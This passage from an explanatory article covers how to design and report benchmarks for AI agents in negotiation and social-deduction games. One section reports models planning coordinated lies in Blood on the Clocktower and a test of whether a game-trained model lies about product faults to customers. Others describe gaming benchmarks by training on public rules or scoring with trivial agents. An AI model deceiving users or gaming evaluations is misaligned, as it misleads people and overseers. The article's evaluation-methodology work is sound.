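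A model with 4 billion parameters beats GPT-5-mini by 17 points on the three games it practiced but is slightly behind on the other three, so a leaderboard containing only the first three would make it look like the better social reasoner. Keeping a public benchmark's answers secret, the usual protection for a test, doesn't prevent this, because anyone with the game's code can generate new games and train a model on the results. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), training raised win rates from about 10% to between 95% and 100%, which leaves little room to distinguish one trained model from another.

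A public benchmark should keep some games and opponents unpublished and report results on them separately. It also needs a second set of hidden games for the final score, because developers may use results from the first set to choose among versions of a model.

Practice in games of deception might also change how a model behaves elsewhere. He and colleagues therefore tested the trained model in 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product it is selling.

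| Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Conceals or evades | States a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 240 rounds of practice | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

After practice, the model lied outright less often and evaded more, but the share of truthful conversations stayed about the same as after imitation. Similarly, in the games it told fewer provable lies but more often accused players who were innocent according to the information it had. GPT-6-Luna both played the human and judged the answers, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing versions of the same model.

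### Lying as a team

Larger and newer models can coordinate much more elaborate deceptions. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had recent models play Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which players have special powers and some receive false information. The evil players know one another from the start, and one of them, the Demon, kills a player each night. The good players win by executing the Demon.

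In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team. Its Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. A teammate, whose power didn't require it to stay alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The village executed the teammate, and a good player's power then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player and won.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 controlled an evil player who would become the new Demon if the old one died. In its private reasoning, it noted that the "town wouldn't have any way to know". It joined the vote against its own Demon and proposed that, if the game continued, the village should next execute the player claiming to be the Saint. That player accepted the deal. The player really was the Saint, and the evil team wins if the Saint is executed.

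The private messages and reasoning show that the players planned these deceptions. Two games are enough to establish that recent models can do this, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require going through all the games and counting, for example, how many sacrifices led the village to trust the Demon. The games also can't show whether the models would deceive people elsewhere, since the rules require evil players to lie.

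Patel's ratings come from 386 games in which one model controlled the whole good team and another the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra is about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to winning 92% of games between the two. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, but the design is less suited to measuring small gaps. If there were ten models, for example, 386 games would be fewer than nine per pair. As in SocialGym, the ratings cover only teamwork between copies of one model.

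An overall rating also combines two skills that SocialGym rates separately, lying and catching liars. According to *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the results, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are nearly level as the evil team. OpenAI's models do better as the good team, where they are more skeptical of isolated pieces of evidence. If that is right, OpenAI's lead is evidence that its models are harder to fool, but hardly any evidence that they are better liars.

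Clocktower Radio's design is better suited to comparing the two sides. Each match consists of mirrored games between two models, and the leaderboard gives a margin of error for each rating and separate win rates for good and evil. Since April 2026, both games in a match have also started from the same random seed, so neither model gets an easier initial setup.

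## A complete specification, worked through

Another team can rerun the chair sale only if the designer writes down every choice that could change a score. It is best to start with the claim that a good score should support, since every other choice depends on it. For the chair sale, the claim could be that a model infers a seller's lowest price from the seller's offers and bargains accordingly.

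The claim has two parts, and a model can satisfy one without the other. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues had each model report its moves along with an estimate of the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates of the 13 models but came ninth in surplus. The strong models' estimates didn't improve over ten rounds, and some got worse, although every new offer gave them more evidence.

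A buyer can also earn a good share without inferring anything, as the first section's buyer did by raising its offer 5 dollars at a time. The designer should therefore search for the best fixed schedule, the list of offers that earns the most on average when the buyer ignores the seller's prices. Before testing any model, the designer can write down what the claim predicts, which is that the buyer's estimate of the limit will get closer to the truth as offers come in and that the buyer will earn more than the best fixed schedule. A model that beats the schedule without improving its estimate may be using the seller's offers but be unable to express what it has learned as a number.

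### One row for each choice

The table specifies the chair sale on top of TERMS-Bench's programmed counterpart. Each comparison run changes one row and leaves the others alone.

| Choice | Fixed value | What the agents know | What the software logs | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and goal | The model buys in half of the episodes and sells in half, to gain as many dollars as possible | Their own role and goal | The instructions for each role | A goal of finishing ahead of the other side |
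| Limits | The software draws new limits for each episode, and a third of the draws allow no deal | Their own limit, and that a deal may be impossible | Both limits and the random seed | The model also learns the other side's limit |
| Counterpart | The program, in six kinds | Nothing about its kind or formulas | Its kind, urgency and stance, and its chance of accepting each offer | Language models and people in the same role |
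| Visibility | Both sides see all offers and messages | This rule | Every prompt, exactly as delivered | The counterpart sends prices without messages |
| Opening move | Each side opens half of the episodes | Who opens | The order of moves | Both sides name a price at the same time |
| Binding moves | Only the price field counts, and nobody may take back a concession | This rule | The price field and the message | Agents may take back concessions |
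| Stopping rule | Acceptance, exit or the end of round 10 | The cap, the current round, and that no deal pays nothing | Which condition ended the episode | A cap of 20 rounds |
| Memory | The full transcript of this episode and nothing from earlier ones | This rule | The transcript | Only the last two prices |
| Replies | 8,000 tokens including reasoning, then one retry, then a forfeit | The limit and the penalty | Raw replies, their length and any retries | A limit of 16,000 tokens |
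| Estimate | The model reports its estimate of the other side's limit with each move | That the other side can't see it | The estimate and the true limit | No estimate |
| Wording | "Agree on a price" | The instructions | The full text | "Haggle", and a version with payoffs only |
| Model settings | One dated version, temperature 0, highest reasoning effort | Nothing | Version, date and settings | Temperature 1, with five runs per episode |
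| Score | Share of the surplus, with false agreements reported separately | That they should gain dollars | The price and both sides' gains | Average dollars instead of shares |

The estimate needs its own row because asking for it may change the bargaining. A buyer that has to guess the seller's limit every round gets a strong hint about what the benchmark tests, and may reason about the limit only because of that hint.

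Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. TERMS-Bench sets it to 0 and runs each episode once, which makes results easier to reproduce but doesn't show how much a model's play varies from run to run. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used a temperature of 1 because their bluffing game has an equilibrium in which players randomize, and a model that always makes its most probable move can't randomize.

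The comparison runs can be much smaller than the main test. Repeating all 1,800 episodes for each of 13 rows would take 23,400 episodes per model, while 200 episodes per row would take 2,600. By a rough calculation explained below, 200 episodes in which a deal is possible are enough to measure a change in the surplus share to within about 0.035, or 70 cents on a surplus of 20 dollars. But changing one row at a time can miss combined effects. For example, a short reply limit might do no harm with a short prompt but cut off a model that has to reason about a long transcript.

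### Crossing the conditions

Zhang and colleagues combined every bargaining situation with every kind of counterpart, role and opener, and ran 25 episodes of each combination:

$$3 \times 6 \times 2 \times 2 \times 25 = 1{,}800.$$

The three situations are an ordinary negotiation, one in which the counterpart tends to be more urgent, and one in which no deal is possible. Because the design is fully crossed, buyers and sellers face the same mix of situations, counterparts and openers. If a model's average scores as buyer and as seller differ, an easier mix of opponents can't be the reason.

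Each episode also serves several comparisons at once. The same 1,800 episodes compare the two roles, the two openers, the three situations and the six counterparts, but with different precision. The last column gives the margin of error for a rate near 50%:

| Episodes averaged | Number | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,800 | ±2.3 points |
| One role, or one opener | 900 | ±3.3 points |
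| One situation | 600 | ±4.0 points |
| One kind of counterpart | 300 | ±5.7 points |
| A single combination | 25 | ±19.6 points |

A report can safely compare a model's results as buyer and seller, but it should draw only limited conclusions about how the model does when it goes first as buyer against an aggressive counterpart and no deal is possible. The model is the buyer in 900 episodes, but the claim about inferring a seller's limit rests only on the 600 where a deal is possible.

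Adding two wordings to the design would double the number of combinations from 72 to 144. The designer could keep 25 episodes for each combination and run 3,600, or cut to 12 for each and run 1,728. The second option would barely reduce the precision of the overall averages, but it would make the estimates for single combinations, which were already imprecise, even less useful.

### The same episodes for every model

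A model that happened to get more patient sellers and wider bargaining ranges could score higher just because its episodes were easier. TERMS-Bench avoids this by using the same seeds for every model. A seed is a number that determines all of a program's random draws, so every model gets the same episodes.

Shared episodes also make comparisons more precise, because much of the luck cancels out when the designer subtracts one model's result from another's in the same episode. If each model's share varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two models' shares have correlation $\rho$, the margin of error for the difference over $n$ episodes is

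$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

TERMS-Bench's published margins of error imply a $\sigma$ of about 0.25 for strong models. With 1,200 feasible episodes, the margin of error on the difference between two models is 0.020 if their results are uncorrelated and 0.014 if the correlation is 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 leads GLM-5.1 by 0.008, so running both on the same episodes would separate them only if their results had a correlation of about 0.85 or more.

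Two models that make different offers soon end up in different negotiations, even with the same seed. If the software draws random numbers only when it needs them, an extra draw early in one negotiation will shift every later draw in it. The designer can avoid this by fixing a separate random number for each purpose in each round. The seller's random number in round 6 is then the same for every model that gets that far.

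### How many games are enough?

When models play each other, the number of games depends on the smallest gap that the designer wants to detect. A lead of 50 Elo points means winning about 57.2% of games, or 7.2 percentage points more than an equal opponent would. Pechon-Elkins and Chun use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed win rate $\hat{p}$ is likely to stray from the true rate $p$ in $n$ independent games:

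$$P(|\hat{p} - p| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and $\varepsilon$ to 0.072 gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.072^2} \approx 356.$$

| Gap in Elo points | Win rate of the stronger model | Games per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53.6% | 1,430 |
| 50 | 57.2% | 356 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 95 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 28 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of games. The bound is conservative because it holds for any results between 0 and 1. The usual normal approximation gives about half as many games for the same margin. But both calculations only limit how often two equal models appear to differ by that much. If one model is 50 points stronger, its observed win rate will fall below 57.2% about half the time. Detecting that gap 80% of the time with an ordinary test takes about 380 games, so 356 is a reasonable number.

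Seven models form 21 pairs, which would need 7,476 games of each type. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran only 10 to 18 games of each type per pair and pooled them, so each model's rating used its games against all the others. The ratings had a median standard error of 40 points. If the errors in two ratings are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 57 points, so the researchers couldn't detect a 50-point gap even with pooling. They make no claims about individual pairs. Pooling also assumes that the models' results don't form a cycle.

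The chair benchmark needs fewer games because every model plays the program rather than the other models. For TERMS-Bench's 13 models, 356 games per pair would mean 27,768 games. If each model instead plays 1,800 episodes against the program, the total is 23,400, and every pair can be compared on the same 1,800 episodes. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in surplus share, the designer needs about 390 feasible episodes per model if the two models' results are uncorrelated, or about 200 if their results on shared episodes have a correlation of 0.5.

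### What existing standards cover

None of the published checklists for reporting simulations and benchmarks covers the whole table. The oldest of the four discussed here is the Overview, Design concepts and Details (ODD) protocol, developed for agent-based models, in which simple programs interact by fixed rules. *Beyond Preset Identities* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ODD as structuring a model's purpose, scheduling, initialization and evaluation. In the chair example, these correspond to the claim, the order of moves, the starting limits and the score. ODD predates language-model agents, so a designer has to add the prompt wording and model settings.

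*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) deals with simulated societies of language models. Its name stands for six requirements:

- *Profile*: agents have different backgrounds.
- *Interaction*: they respond to what others actually do, not to statistics supplied by the researcher.
- *Memory*: they keep and update what they have learned.
- *Minimal-Control*: their instructions don't dictate the result.
- *Unawareness*: they don't know what the experiment tests.
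- *Realism*: researchers compare the results with data from real people when they claim a likeness.

The paper's September 2026 version audits 576 studies, 26 of them on negotiation. Nearly all the negotiation studies with enough information to assess met the first three requirements. About half met Minimal-Control and Unawareness, and 15.4% met Realism.

Breaking these requirements can change results. One earlier simulation of fake news prompted agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. When the PIMMUR researchers removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. But when they redesigned a simulation of how friendships form, the pattern was similar to the original.

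PIMMUR is meant for claims about human society, so it needs some adjustment for a test of competence. In such a test, telling a buyer to pay as little as possible is part of the task rather than an improper hint. Unawareness still matters, because six recent models identified the aim of an experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. For studies about dividing a sum of money, at least half of the models identified the aim every time. A model that recognizes a textbook game may also repeat the textbook answer, which is another reason to vary the wording.

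Zhou and colleagues compared conversations scripted by a single model with conversations between separate agents. They want every study to report what each agent could see, and they propose a "simulation card" that records this along with the intended use and measures of success. They acknowledge that their own simulations leave out turn-taking and memory.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether a task requires the skill it is supposed to test, whether the checker recognizes success correctly, and whether the report discloses the benchmark's weaknesses. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with the tasks, seven with the checker, and all ten had gaps in their reports.

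One of the ten was tau-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the assistant passes if the database stays the same. An agent that returned empty replies therefore passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The chair benchmark has the same weakness if its main score is the share of episodes with the right ending. No deal is possible in a third of the episodes, so a buyer that never makes an offer would score 33%. Under the checklist, designers should publish the results of such trivial agents.

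| Standard | Choices it covers | What the chair's designer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Claim, order of moves, starting limits, score | Wording, model settings |
| PIMMUR | Roles, counterparts, memory, wording, comparison with people | Opening move, stopping rule, sample size |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claim, visibility, score | Order of moves, memory, stopping rule |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Claim, hidden answers, scoring code, trivial agents, statistical tests | Opening move, memory, what each side knows |

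None of the four specifically covers the limit on reply length or the treatment of unusable replies, the two choices that ruined many of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's original results. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist does advise checking trial runs for odd results, which might have caught the problem.

A checklist also helps designers disclose what a benchmark lacks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which presents a benchmark for research agents, applies the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and reports that the benchmark's main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers. The chair benchmark's checklist would have to list the same gap until people had played it.

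### A checker that changed the ranking

A written description can be accurate and still omit the detail that determines the scores. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) found an example in tau-bench. To score an episode, the software records the database's final state, resets the database and carries out the correct solution. It then compares the two states but doesn't restore the one the assistant left.

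This doesn't affect the first score, which is the only one tau-bench's own software uses. Chen's software scored each episode again after the conversation had ended. By then the database contained the correct solution, so 94.3% of the 4,320 episodes passed. The corrected rate was 65.5%. The correction lowered each of the four assistants' success rates by between 24 and 34 percentage points and changed which of them came first.

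Chen could correct the scores without rerunning any model because the records contained every action the assistants had taken. Replaying those actions on a clean database showed what each assistant had done. Chen would have had to rerun the study if the records had contained only the final scores.

The study is strong evidence for publishing the code, settings and raw records as well as a description. The description "we ran four assistants on tau-bench" would fit both the wrong scores and the right ones. Adding the version number might not be enough to tell them apart, since one proposed fix is an optional setting that is off by default. Publishing the full material lets others find and repair such errors, though it doesn't prevent them.

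Chen also varied whether the simulated customer wrote in English or Chinese. The language made no clear difference to overall success, but one assistant's conversations broke down two to ten times as often in one language as in the other. In a second set of tasks, the effect of language reversed. A report that gives only the success rate, or covers only one set of tasks, would not show this.

Chen wrote eight tests for finding faults in checkers, and several of them suit the chair sale. Scoring an episode twice, or scoring the episodes in a different order, should give the same result. A known correct solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. For the chair, the designer can run the scoring code on a sale at 76 dollars with limits of 70 and 90, and confirm that the buyer's share is 0.70.

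Chen then planted faults in three checkers, and the tests caught 54 of the 57 that measurably changed a checker's behavior. The tests missed the same fault in all three checkers, one that hid its own error messages. Chen designed both the tests and the faults, so the tests may catch a smaller share of unplanned faults.

### When the rules are public

Publishing everything makes it easier to train a model on the chair program. New seeds would stop the model from memorizing the limits in the 1,800 episodes, but not from learning how the seller program behaves. For example, the program never walks away before round 5, so a trained buyer could make very low offers for four rounds without risk.

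The hidden part of the benchmark should therefore include sellers with different rules, not just new episodes. One hidden seller might leave after two very low offers, and another might concede only near the end. Suppose a model's share falls from 0.70 with the public sellers to 0.55 with the hidden ones. Its developer could have tuned it to the public sellers, or the hidden sellers could be tougher. The best fixed schedule helps to distinguish these explanations if the designer chose it before writing the hidden sellers. If the schedule's share falls by a similar proportion, the hidden sellers are probably just tougher.

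Keeping some sellers hidden conflicts with the aim of letting another team rerun the benchmark. One compromise is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the hidden files that would no longer match if anyone altered them. When the designer replaces the hidden sellers, for example once a year, they publish the old files so that anyone can check them against the hash. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist calls for both a private test set and a plan to update it. Zhu and colleagues found that two coding benchmarks, SWE-Lancer and BIRD, had a private test set but no plan to update it.

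### Control and realism

A programmed seller lets the designer explain a failure, but it can't be persuaded or offended. Replacing it with people would make the test more realistic, but the designer would no longer know the rule behind each refusal. The designer can add some kinds of realism without giving up this control. In one extension of TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues kept the programmed counterpart but had the models trade as merchants, with resale values, delivery costs, overheads and orders of up to 50 units.

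Over 192 of these scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best baseline program. GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed, although it had never agreed to a deal beyond its limit in the main test. Adding business details exposed a weakness that hadn't appeared in the simpler test. The researchers still knew exactly how the counterpart behaved, but the added details didn't make it any more human.

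For the chair, a sensible plan is to run most episodes with the program, fewer with language models as sellers, and a small number with people. The language models should come from several developers, because one model with many personas provides less variety than it seems to, as Roytburg and Ippolito found. The designer can then report a result for each kind of seller. These invented surplus shares show why that matters:

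| Seller | Episodes per model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public program | 600 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Hidden programs | 300 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Four language models | 200 | 0.52 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| People | 60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

An average over all episodes would put model A first, mainly because most of the episodes use the public program. Model A's lead against that program is real, but it doesn't extend to any other kind of seller. Model B's results vary less across the four language-model sellers, which may matter more to a company that can't choose whom it negotiates with. With people as sellers, 60 episodes are too few to show which model is better, because each score has a margin of error of about ±0.06.

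The designer should also report a range when records are incomplete. Chen describes an audit method by Gao and Zhou that sorts results by whether the records support them, contradict them or can't settle them. If the records support $P$ successes in $N$ episodes and can't settle another $U$ episodes, the success rate lies between $P/N$ and $(P+U)/N$. For example, if the chair's logs confirm a deal in 540 of 600 episodes and are incomplete for 30 more, the agreement rate is between 90% and 95%.
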